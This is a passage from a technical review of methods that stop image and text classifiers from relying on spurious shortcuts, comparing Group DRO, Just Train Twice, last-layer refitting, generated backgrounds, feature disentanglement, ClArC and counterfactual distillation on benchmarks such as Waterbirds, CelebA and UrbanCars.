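The theorem covers an extreme case, with at most one exception in 2,001 examples. The worst-group error is then at least two thirds for a sufficiently large model, but below a quarter for a model with no capacity to memorise. Simulations with one exception in ten gave a similar result, with a worst-group error of 28.5 per cent for the best small model and about 55 per cent for very large ones. But larger models did better when the groups were balanced or the shortcut was noisier than the core feature. The argument holds only if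 the core feature is noisy. If the bird's shape predicted the label perfectly, a network could use it without memorising anything, and there would have to be another explanation for why networks rely on the background, such as simplicity bias.

Unlike reweighting, subsampling removes most of the majority images that a network using the core feature would have to memorise. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4 per cent of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, ten points lower than the best reweighted network, with about the same average error.

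The weakness of subsampling is that the smallest group limits the size of the whole training set. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues tested subsampling on Waterbirds with small numbers of labelled images. With 25 images per group, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy was 59.0 per cent, below the 67.9 per cent of standard training. With 200 per group, it was 76.2 per cent.

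### Group DRO

Equal weights do not guarantee equal losses, because some groups are harder than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the largest group loss instead of the average. It keeps a weight q_g for each group and updates these weights during training. At each step, with L_g as the loss on group g and η as a step size, it

1. multiplies each q_g by exp(η·L_g), then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1;
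2. takes an SGD step on the weighted loss, the sum of q_g·L_g over all groups.

Suppose a network has learned only the background and predicts the class that matches it with 95 per cent confidence. Its loss is 0.05 on the two matched groups and 3.0 on the two mismatched ones. The four group weights start at 0.25. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates with η at 0.1, each mismatched group's weight would rise to 0.475 and each matched group's would fall to 0.025. As the network improves on the mismatched groups, the group weights stop moving towards them.

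Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with fixed weights, tuning both on validation data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.4 per cent with Group DRO and 88.0 per cent with fixed weights. On CelebA it was 88.9 per cent with Group DRO and 83.3 per cent with fixed weights. On MultiNLI, Group DRO reached 77.7 per cent, while fixed weights reached 64.8 per cent, slightly worse than standard training. They also constructed a small non-convex example in which Group DRO's solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

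Group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting. Once a network fits every training image, all the group losses are near zero, so even the largest can hardly be reduced further. A strong penalty on the squared size of the network's weights prevents this, as does early stopping, which ends training before the network has memorised the exceptions. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50.

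| Training | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, until the data fits | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| One pass through the data | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularisation without rebalancing makes accuracy on the small groups worse. The regularised network cannot fit every image, and standard training leaves most of the errors in the small groups because they contribute little to the average loss. Group DRO shifts errors away from these groups. The strong regularisation penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where the language model BERT needed early stopping instead.

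Even with a strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points on the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. With C at 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, which pushes training towards a lower loss on the smaller group, where the model is likely to generalise worse. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent.

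The group labels do not have to be exact. On CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with a label for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9 per cent accuracy on the original worst group, compared with 86.7 per cent with the correct groups.

In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) added a penalty to the worst-group loss used in Group DRO. They compute the average feature vector of each group, take the difference between groups that share a label but not a background, and penalise the final layer's weights for aligning with that difference. They reported a worst-group accuracy of 91.2 per cent on Waterbirds, compared with 78.6 per cent for Group DRO, a figure they took from a different team's tests. The original Group DRO figure was 91.4 per cent, so the apparent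 gain depends on which baseline is used. The method still needs group labels for all the training images.

### Using a first network's errors

Labelling the groups is expensive, and it requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the errors of a first network as a substitute. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, describe it as follows. A first network trains in the standard way, with settings that encourage it to rely on the shortcut. The training images it misclassifies form an error set E. A new network then trains from the start with the loss

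λ·(sum of losses in E) + (sum of losses outside E).

On Waterbirds, if the first network used only the background, E would contain exactly the 240 exceptions. Setting λ to 19 would then nearly balance the backgrounds within each class. The 56 waterbirds on land would count as 1,064, close to the 1,057 on water, and the 184 landbirds on water would count as 3,496, close to the 3,498 on land. Landbirds would still outnumber waterbirds. The first network's training has to stop early, because a fully trained network would classify every training image correctly and leave E empty.

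Real first networks also make errors that have nothing to do with the background. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculated how much these errors dilute the set. If the shortcut agrees with the label on a share ρ of the images and the network departs from the shortcut on a share ε, the share of true exceptions in E is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

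With ρ at 0.95 and ε at 0.02, the share of exceptions is 72 per cent, or about 235 exceptions to 91 ordinary images. If ε rises to 0.10, the share falls to 32 per cent, because ordinary images are so much more common that even a low error rate among them produces many errors.

Zhu and colleagues found that the error set for a version of JTT on Waterbirds contained 78.6 per cent of the worst group's images, but these made up only 24.1 per cent of the set. That low share may not mean the set was poorly chosen. If the worst group was the 56 waterbirds on land, they would make up only 23 per cent of even a perfect set of all 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds, since the other 184 are landbirds on water.

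Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains two networks at the same time. The first has a loss that exaggerates its reliance on the shortcut, (1 − p^k)/k, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and k is a constant, typically 0.7. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^k. An image with p at 0.95 keeps almost all of its gradient, while one with p at 0.05 keeps about 12 per cent, so the first network largely ignores the exceptions. The second network trains on every image with the weight

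L₁/(L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on that image. If the first network has learned the background and the second has learned nothing yet, an exception gets a weight of 0.81 and an ordinary image 0.07.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) reports results collected from earlier work. In these results, standard training has a worst-group accuracy of 72.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 47.2 per cent on CelebA. JTT raised these to 86.7 and 81.1 per cent, and Learning from Failure raised them to 78.0 and 77.2 per cent. On CivilComments, Learning from Failure made almost no difference, reaching 58.8 per cent compared with 57.4 per cent for standard training.

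Both methods assume that exceptions are the images a biased network gets wrong. They would therefore also give more influence to images that are mislabelled or difficult for other reasons. JTT also needs values for λ and the stopping time, which researchers usually choose by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. So although JTT doesn't need group labels for the training set, someone still has to know what the shortcut is to label the validation images.

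### Refitting the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is based on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that networks trained in the standard way often learn the core feature but give it too little weight. If the features are already good, retraining the whole network is unnecessary.

DFR trains a network in the standard way, discards its final layer and keeps the rest fixed. It then passes a group-balanced set of new images through the network and records each image's feature vector z. It fits a linear classifier to these vectors by minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·z + b))) plus a penalty on the size of w, where y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background does not predict the label in the balanced set, so the new classifier gains nothing by using it. The images should be new to the network because it has often memorised the exceptions in its training set, and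 its features then make those exceptions easier to classify than similar images it has not seen.

This takes few images. DFR normally uses half of the validation set, which for Waterbirds includes about 66 images from the smallest groups. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists DFR's worst-group accuracy as 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and 88.3 per cent on CelebA. Group DRO needs group labels for the entire training set to achieve similar results.

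DFR can, however, lower worst-group accuracy when very few labelled images are available. Ahsan and colleagues tested it on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which half of the benign lesions but only 0.5 per cent of the malignant ones appear with a coloured bandage. A ResNet-50 with standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 33.5 per cent. DFR lowered this to 20.6 per cent with 25 labelled images per group (100 in total), and raised it to 73.0 per cent with 200 per group. The final layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 features as input, so it can fit 100 images in many ways, most of which do not generalise. Ahsan and colleagues reached 74.9 per cent with the same 100 images by finding and switching off internal features that tracked the bandage.

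DFR also cannot supply a core feature that the network never learned. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's test with stacked images, a refitted layer reached only about half the accuracy of a network trained on the photographs alone. Ahsan and colleagues' results for AlexNet, an older image network, suggest a similar limit on Waterbirds. More labels did not help DFR, which scored 58.4 per cent with 25 labelled images per group and 57.0 per cent with 200. With the same increase in labels, subsampling, which normally retrains the whole network, improved from 53.1 to 72.1 per cent.

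A low score after refitting does not always mean that the features are poor. Zhu and colleagues applied DFR to fixed features from a ResNet-50 version of CLIP and obtained 73.2 per cent on Waterbirds. Another way of fitting a linear classifier to the same features gave 84.3 per cent, so DFR had not made full use of the information in them.

### Inferring groups without labels

Recent methods combine DFR's refitting step, which takes little compute, with better guesses about which images are exceptions. The better result in Zhu and colleagues' test came from their own method, Project-Probe-Aggregate, which improves on JTT's error set. CLIP can turn a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" into a vector in the same space as its image features. Project-Probe-Aggregate removes the directions of the class names from the image features and trains a classifier on what remains. Without much of the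 information about the bird, this classifier depends more on the background, so its errors identify the exceptions better. The errors included 80.4 per cent of the images in the worst group, and these images made up 44.3 per cent of all the errors.

The method then trains a linear classifier to predict both the label and whether the biased classifier was wrong. During training, it adds the logarithm of each inferred group's share to that group's score. If the inferred groups were exact, this would lower the score for a waterbird on land by 4.1 points relative to a landbird on land, and the classifier would have to learn a score 4.1 points higher to compensate. The method drops this adjustment when the classifier is in use, so the rare group keeps the learned increase. Finally, the method adds together the weights of the groups that share a label.

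Worst-group accuracy was 84.3 per cent on Waterbirds and 91.1 per cent on CelebA, compared with 86.8 and 91.5 per cent when the same procedure used the true groups. On CelebA, it fell to 70.0 per cent when the class names were not removed. Zhu and colleagues chose the final model by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so they still needed some group labels.

Garg and colleagues trained a network to predict inferred groups as well as classes. Their neural classification tree first learns the ordinary labels, then splits each class into easy examples, which it classified correctly, and hard examples, which it got wrong. With two classes, this gives four categories. The network trains again to predict these categories and can repeat the split. The highest-scoring category gives both the class and the inferred group, so a user can see whether the network classified a bird as typical or as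 an exception.

On Waterbirds, the hard landbird category contained 82.2 per cent of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird category contained 74.4 per cent of the waterbirds on land. The easy landbird category contained 92.3 per cent of the landbirds on land. Applied to the training counts, these rates would put 151 landbirds on water in the hard landbird category, but also about 270 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 86.1 per cent on CelebA. On a set of digits in which the digit 8 was rare, the tree did no better than standard training. Garg and colleagues chose how many times to divide the classes by using accuracy on the worst inferred group, which requires no group labels.

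Ye and colleagues' Evidential Alignment tries to use the network's uncertainty as well as its errors. It keeps the features fixed and trains a final layer that outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K classes. The predicted probability of class k is (e_k + 1)/S, where S is the total evidence plus K, and the uncertainty is u = K/S. With two classes, u is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the total evidence is 18. A penalty discourages the layer from outputting unnecessary evidence. The method then refits the layer on held-out images, with equal numbers from each class, giving correctly classified images a weight of 1 and misclassified ones a weight of u.

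Because u can never exceed 1, Ye and colleagues' formula never gives a misclassified image more weight than a correct one, and it gives a confident error very little, although they describe it as giving more weight to uncertain errors. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using held-out images and balancing the classes. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over three random seeds, was 92.2 per cent on Waterbirds, 84.4 per cent on CelebA and 74.5 per cent on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it fell to 83.0 per cent when the refitting used a tenth of the held-out validation set instead of half. Ye and colleagues chose the final model by its accuracy on the worst class, which again needs no group labels.

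CHORD, which Li and colleagues developed, looks for exceptions with several networks because an exception that is hard to see in one network's features may stand out in another's. For a ResNet-50 image classifier, the method uses six other pretrained image encoders.

1. In each encoder's feature space, it calculates the average position of each class and marks the images that lie closer to another class's average than to their own.
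2. It returns to the features of the network that needs correcting and learns to shrink those features that separate the marked images from the rest of their class.
3. It keeps a marked image if the image was also out of place in this network and shrinking moves it back to its own class.
4. It refits the final layer on batches in which half the images are ones it kept, chosen more often if several encoders agree, and half are ordinary.

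CHORD's worst-group accuracy was 93.1 per cent on Waterbirds, 89.1 per cent on CelebA and 75.3 per cent on MultiNLI. On CelebA, it was 84.3 per cent when CHORD used only the original network's features. It fell to 75.3 per cent when Li and colleagues replaced the six encoders' markings with random ones, so the extra encoders contribute information. These figures are averages over ten refits of the final layer on one trained network. With three separately trained networks, the CelebA average was similar, at 88.6 per cent. CHORD also needs a network that has learned the core feature.

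CHORD's ten-point lead over DFR on CivilComments may not be real. Li and colleagues list 80.5 per cent for CHORD and 70.1 per cent for DFR, but Ye and colleagues list 81.8 per cent for DFR on the same dataset. The two DFR scores probably refer to different groupings, because Ye and colleagues used only four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity.

The next table compares what the methods require and lists their worst-group accuracy in per cent. All the scores come from the researchers' own tests or from results they collected. Project-Probe-Aggregate used CLIP's features.

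| Method | Group labels for fitting | Group labels for choosing the model | Fits on validation images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All training images | Yes | No | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Just Train Twice | None | Yes | No | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| DFR | Half the validation set | Yes | Yes | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | None | Yes | No | 84.3 | 91.1 |
| Neural classification tree | None | No | No | 88.0 | 86.1 |
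| Evidential Alignment | None | No | Yes | 92.2 | 84.4 |
| CHORD | None | No | Yes | 93.1 | 89.1 |

The column on validation images matters because the Waterbirds validation set is already balanced across backgrounds within each class. It has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. Drawing equal numbers from each class therefore gives four nearly equal groups without group labels. Evidential Alignment does this, and CHORD also fits its final layer on these images, so their Waterbirds scores benefit from balancing that the dataset's creators did by hand. CelebA is a harder test of inferring groups, because only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in its validation set are men. On CelebA, CHORD still matches DFR without using group labels, while Evidential Alignment falls about four points behind. On MultiNLI, Group DRO's 77.7 per cent from 2019 is still higher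 than either method's score.

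## Remedies that change the training images or the learned features

Rebalancing can only give more weight to exceptions that are already in the training set, so it can't help if no training image shows a waterbird on land. Other remedies create the missing examples, change the network's features, train several models that use different features, or start from weights learned on other data.

### Generating new backgrounds

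In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) give every training image several new backgrounds and train a network to ignore the differences between them.

1. An object detector finds the bird from its name, and a segmentation network marks its pixels.
2. An image generator fills in everything else from a written prompt. Waterbirds has four prompts (an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest), so each photograph yields four new versions. The method pastes the original bird back in and discards any version in which the detector no longer finds it.
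3. The network learns to give two versions of the same bird similar feature vectors.
4. The network then learns the labels, with equal weight on each group for two epochs and Group DRO for four more. The early layers learn at a tenth of the final layer's rate, which protects what they learned in step 3.

The loss in step 3, for an image with feature vector z, is

−log [ e^(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ e^(s(z, z′)/τ) ]

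where z⁺ is the vector of the other version of the same bird, the sum runs over all other images in the batch, s is cosine similarity and τ is 0.2. A network that encodes the background places a duck on a lake close to other birds on lakes and far from the same duck in a forest, so its loss is high.

The new images also weaken the shortcut directly. Adding two versions with water backgrounds and two with land backgrounds for each of the 4,756 training photographs lowers the share of birds on matching backgrounds from 95 to 59 per cent.

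The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the spread over three runs. Decompose-and-Compose is an earlier method that recombines parts of existing images.

| Training | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| DFR | 92.3 ± 0.4 | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.4 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 3.2 |
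| Generated backgrounds | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

Only MetaShift shows a lead larger than the spread. Its training images show dogs outdoors and cats indoors, and its test images show both on shelves. In the NICO++ subset, foxes and wolves both appear in all four training contexts. Guessing the animal from the context would be right only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "wolf". NICO++ therefore mostly tests how well a network recognises animals in unfamiliar scenery.

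On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy depended as much on the details of training as on the images. It was 89.6 per cent without step 3, lower than for Group DRO with no generated images, and 85.8 per cent with the same learning rate in every layer.

Users of the method must know that the shortcut lies outside the object, choose prompts that vary it, and supply group labels for the training and validation images. The method could not correct a hair-colour classifier that relies on gender, because cutting the person out from the background would keep the gender cues.

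### Separating features inside the network

A patient's sex affects too much of a chest X-ray to simply be cut out of the image. Feature disentanglement trains the network to store the core feature and the shortcut in separate parts of its internal representation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several ways to do this.

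Their networks reduce each image to four numbers. Two of them, z₁, predict the disease, and the other two, z₂, predict the shortcut. Training minimises

(classification loss) + λ·D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how closely the two halves are related and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods differ in their choice of D:

- Distance correlation takes the distances between all pairs of images in a batch, once using z₁ and once using z₂, and measures how well the two sets of distances agree. It is zero only if the halves are independent.
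- Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains an extra network to tell real pairs of z₁ and z₂ from shuffled ones. The better it succeeds, the larger the penalty.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distribution of z₁ with that of z₂.

They also tested adversarial training, in which a second classifier learns to predict the shortcut from the unsplit representation and the encoder learns to make that classifier fail.

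In the main experiment, Müller and Berens trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays from the CheXpert collection. They selected training images so that the diagnosis agreed with the patient's sex 95 per cent of the time. They then tested the networks on the original test set, a balanced set in which sex carried no information about the diagnosis, and an inverted set in which the training pattern was reversed. The scores are AUROC, the chance in per cent that a network ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 50. The fourth column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the part of the representation used for the diagnosis, where 50 is ideal. The last column gives results for retinal scans, where the shortcut was an artificial image filter.

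| Training | X-rays, original | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, inverted | Sex predicted from diagnosis features | Retinal scans, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79 | 79 | 46 | 85 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 88 | 84 | 67 | 90 |
| Adversarial | 83 | 83 | 64 | 69 | 93 |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 79 | 49 | 76 | 88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88 | 88 | 85 | 54 | 98 |
| MINE | 88 | 88 | 85 | 52 | 97 |
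| MMD | 74 | 74 | 49 | 82 | 82 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone produced almost all of the gain, even though the diagnosis features still revealed the patient's sex. Adding distance correlation removed most of the information about sex but raised the inverted score by only one point, within the spread of four to five points across training runs. Distance correlation helped more on the retinal scans.

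Distance correlation probably needs rebalancing to remove a conflict between its penalty and the task. If diagnosis and sex agree in 95 per cent of training images, two halves that predict them perfectly cannot be independent. However, MINE did well without rebalancing, so this cannot be the whole explanation. MINE took 52 minutes to converge on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

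MMD is zero whenever the two halves have the same distribution, even if one is a copy of the other, so minimising it does not make them independent. When a network was trained on the retinal scans with MMD and rebalancing, a classifier could still detect the filter from the network's diagnosis features with 96 per cent accuracy.

### Suppressing a shortcut direction

Disentanglement requires training a network from the start with a shortcut label for every image. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which corrects a trained network. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues.

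P-ClArC compares images with and without the shortcut and finds the direction v in which the network's internal activations differ. It then replaces each image's activations a with

a′ = a − v·(vᵀ(a − ā))

where v has length 1 and ā is the average for images without the shortcut. If an image measures 5 along v and the average is 1, the method sets it to 1 and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. This needs no further training, but it also removes any part of the core feature that lies along v. If the core feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with v, the projection leaves only 60 per cent of its strength.

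Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, proposed a gentler correction, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC). It fine-tunes the later layers with an additional penalty,

λ·(∇ₐf(a)·v)²

where ∇ₐf(a) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations. The penalty is large if a small step along v changes the output. The earlier layers stay fixed, because otherwise the network could move the shortcut to a different direction. The penalty can also apply to a single class. A network can then learn to ignore a timestamp when it identifies a fish but still use similar digits to recognise a digital clock.

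In one test, Dreyer and colleagues hid a message in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images from one class. They then measured accuracy on clean images and on images that all contained the message. Each cell shows both accuracies in per cent, with clean accuracy first.

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 / 34.9 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 84.2 / 62.9 |
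| P-ClArC | 75.1 / 49.0 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3 / 57.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

P-ClArC severely degraded EfficientNet-B0's performance. RR-ClArC improved every network on the altered images but lowered scores on clean images by 2 to 6 points. In all twelve combinations of network and dataset, RR-ClArC did at least as well as P-ClArC on images with the shortcut.

Both methods depend on finding the right direction. Dreyer and colleagues added an artefact to images and measured how the activations of VGG-16 changed. A direction calculated from the covariance between activations and shortcut labels had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while directions taken from linear classifiers, the usual choice, had a similarity below 0.6.

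### Correcting a network with counterfactual images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) does not need anyone to name the shortcut beforehand. A counterfactual is an image altered just enough to change the network's answer. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the procedure, which works as follows for a bird classifier:

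1. An image generator alters a photograph of a landbird until the network answers "waterbird".
2. A teacher, who may be a person or another model, judges whether the bird itself has changed.
3. If only the background has changed, the method adds the new image to the training set with the label "landbird".
4. The network trains again on the larger set, and the cycle repeats.

Step 3 produces the images of landbirds on water that the training set lacks, so CFKD can work even when the original data has no exceptions. CFKD chooses the final model by feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals from validation images in which the teacher agrees that the core feature has changed.

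Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five tasks. The shortcut was background brightness when classifying the brightness of a square, a copyright tag when detecting smiles, gender when detecting blond hair, the hospital when detecting cancer in tissue samples (Camelyon17), and size when classifying the growth stage of ovarian follicles. In the first four tasks, which used 1,000 images each, the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label. The table gives the average of the four group accuracies, in per cent.

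| Task | Standard | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first on four of the five tasks, and Delzer and Bender (2026) also ranked it first in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

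The comparison is hard to interpret because the teacher in most of these tests was a network trained on data without the shortcut, and anyone who had such a network could use it directly. The results are better read as an estimate of what CFKD could achieve with a reliable human teacher. On the squares, a human teacher did improve the network, though less than the model teacher did, while a teacher that answered at random reduced the network's accuracy to chance. The results also depend on the image generator. With three other generators, CFKD brought no improvement on Camelyon17.

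Human feedback on a real medical task has had less testing. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a person guided three rounds of training on the follicles, with 100 counterfactuals per round. Afterwards, the generator changed the network's answer by removing the cells that define a growing follicle, instead of changing the follicle's size. This suggests the network had switched to the core feature, but there were no unbiased test images to measure its accuracy.

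### Training models that disagree

If the background matches the bird in every training image, the data give no reason to prefer one feature over the other. One response is to train several models that all fit the data but use different features, then choose among them.

Training from different random starting weights is rarely enough, because simplicity bias leads most networks to the same shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore enforced disagreement in *Agree to Disagree* (2022). They train a first model normally. A second model learns the same labels but also has to disagree with the first on a separate set of unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled image is

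−log [ p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to "waterbird". Suppose the first model uses the background and gives a duck in a field a probability of 0.05. If the second model also says 0.05, the penalty is 2.35. If it says 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.10. Using the bird's shape is one way to achieve this without making errors on the training set.

Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) puts several final layers on one shared network and makes their predictions statistically independent on the unlabelled images. Independence is a weaker requirement than constant disagreement. If half the unlabelled birds have a matching background, a model that uses shape and one that uses background are already independent. If all of them match, the two models always give the same answer, and the penalty for dependence can only fall if one of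 them gets worse. The unlabelled images must therefore include some birds with mismatched backgrounds, but nobody has to identify them.

The models all fit the training data, so their accuracy on it does not show which is best. Lee and colleagues ask a person to label a few of the images on which the models disagree most. This takes very little work. If the better of two models is right on 90 per cent of the disputed images, choosing the model that agrees with most of five labels will identify it 99 per cent of the time.

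The main risk is that none of the models uses the core feature, since models can also disagree by using a different shortcut or by making arbitrary errors. In Yunis's experiment with domino images, ordinary test error rose as later networks relied less on the digits.

### Several shortcuts at once

Most benchmarks contain a single known shortcut, but real photographs contain many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether suppressing one shortcut makes a network rely more on another.

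In the UrbanCars dataset, a network must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The images contain two shortcuts, the background (a city or country scene) and an object next to the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). Each shortcut agrees with the label in 95 per cent of training images, independently of the other, so both disagree with the label in only 0.25 per cent.

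The table shows average accuracy, weighted as in the training data, and how far accuracy differs from that average when one or both shortcuts disagree with the label. All figures are in percentage points.

| Method | Average | Background disagrees | Object disagrees | Both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
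| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling, both labels | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When Group DRO had labels only for the background, the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading object more than doubled. Balancing the backgrounds leaves the object as a 95 per cent reliable predictor, so the network can rely on that instead. The correction still helped with cars whose background and object were both misleading, where the drop shrank from 69.2 to 56.5 points.

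Using labels for both shortcuts helps, but the groups become very small. Subsampling all eight groups to the size of the smallest keeps 1 per cent of the images, so average accuracy is low.

Just Train Twice failed because networks learn the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch, the first network's answers matched the background on 82.6 per cent of balanced validation images and the object on 60.6 per cent. After two epochs, both figures were about 71 per cent. Stopping after one epoch therefore mostly finds images whose background suggests the wrong answer, and stopping later finds more images whose object does.

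Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. They added a similar watermark to all the validation images to create ImageNet-W. On these images, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

The evidence that one remedy strengthens another shortcut is weaker here. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on accuracy for the carton class from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase amounts to three images.

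Last Layer Ensemble trains several final layers on shared features. Each layer sees images with a different alteration, such as a new background or an added watermark. Another classifier estimates which alteration a test image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On ImageNet-W, this reduced the loss of accuracy from 25.4 to 6.2 points, while a plain average of the layers reduced it only to 17.8, so the weighting was as important as having several layers. The method needs no shortcut labels for individual images, but someone has to know every type of shortcut and how to alter it.

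In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) later found that even one known shortcut can take several forms. They mapped where networks found evidence related to a shortcut in five image datasets. The maps fell into distinct patterns with different error rates, which an average over the whole dataset would hide. Weakening the features in shortcut regions while strengthening those in task regions generally narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. Masking the shortcut regions in the images was less reliable, and on Waterbirds it widened the gap. Each test involved one known attribute, so the results do not show whether the method would avoid the switching seen in UrbanCars.

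### Starting from pretrained weights

A network pretrained on a large dataset with mostly correct labels may already have good core features before it is trained on data containing the shortcut. Pretraining helps if the earlier task required those features and the shortcut did not predict that task's labels, as with the ResNet-18 that had already learned to recognise dogs and cats.

A model can also learn the shortcut during pretraining. CLIP learned from web data and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet labels, but adding the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP. These images probably explain the effect.

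CLIP's overall accuracy fell by only about 4 points on ImageNet-W, compared with 27 for ResNet-50. A vision transformer of similar size to CLIP, trained only on ImageNet, lost 6 points, so most of the improvement came with the change of network, and CLIP's extra training data may have contributed little.

The effect of pretraining also depends on how the network is adapted. SWAG, a vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost 10.4 points on images with misleading backgrounds when only its final layer was trained on ImageNet, and 4.4 points when all its layers were trained. The same type of network without the extra pretraining lost 5.4 points.

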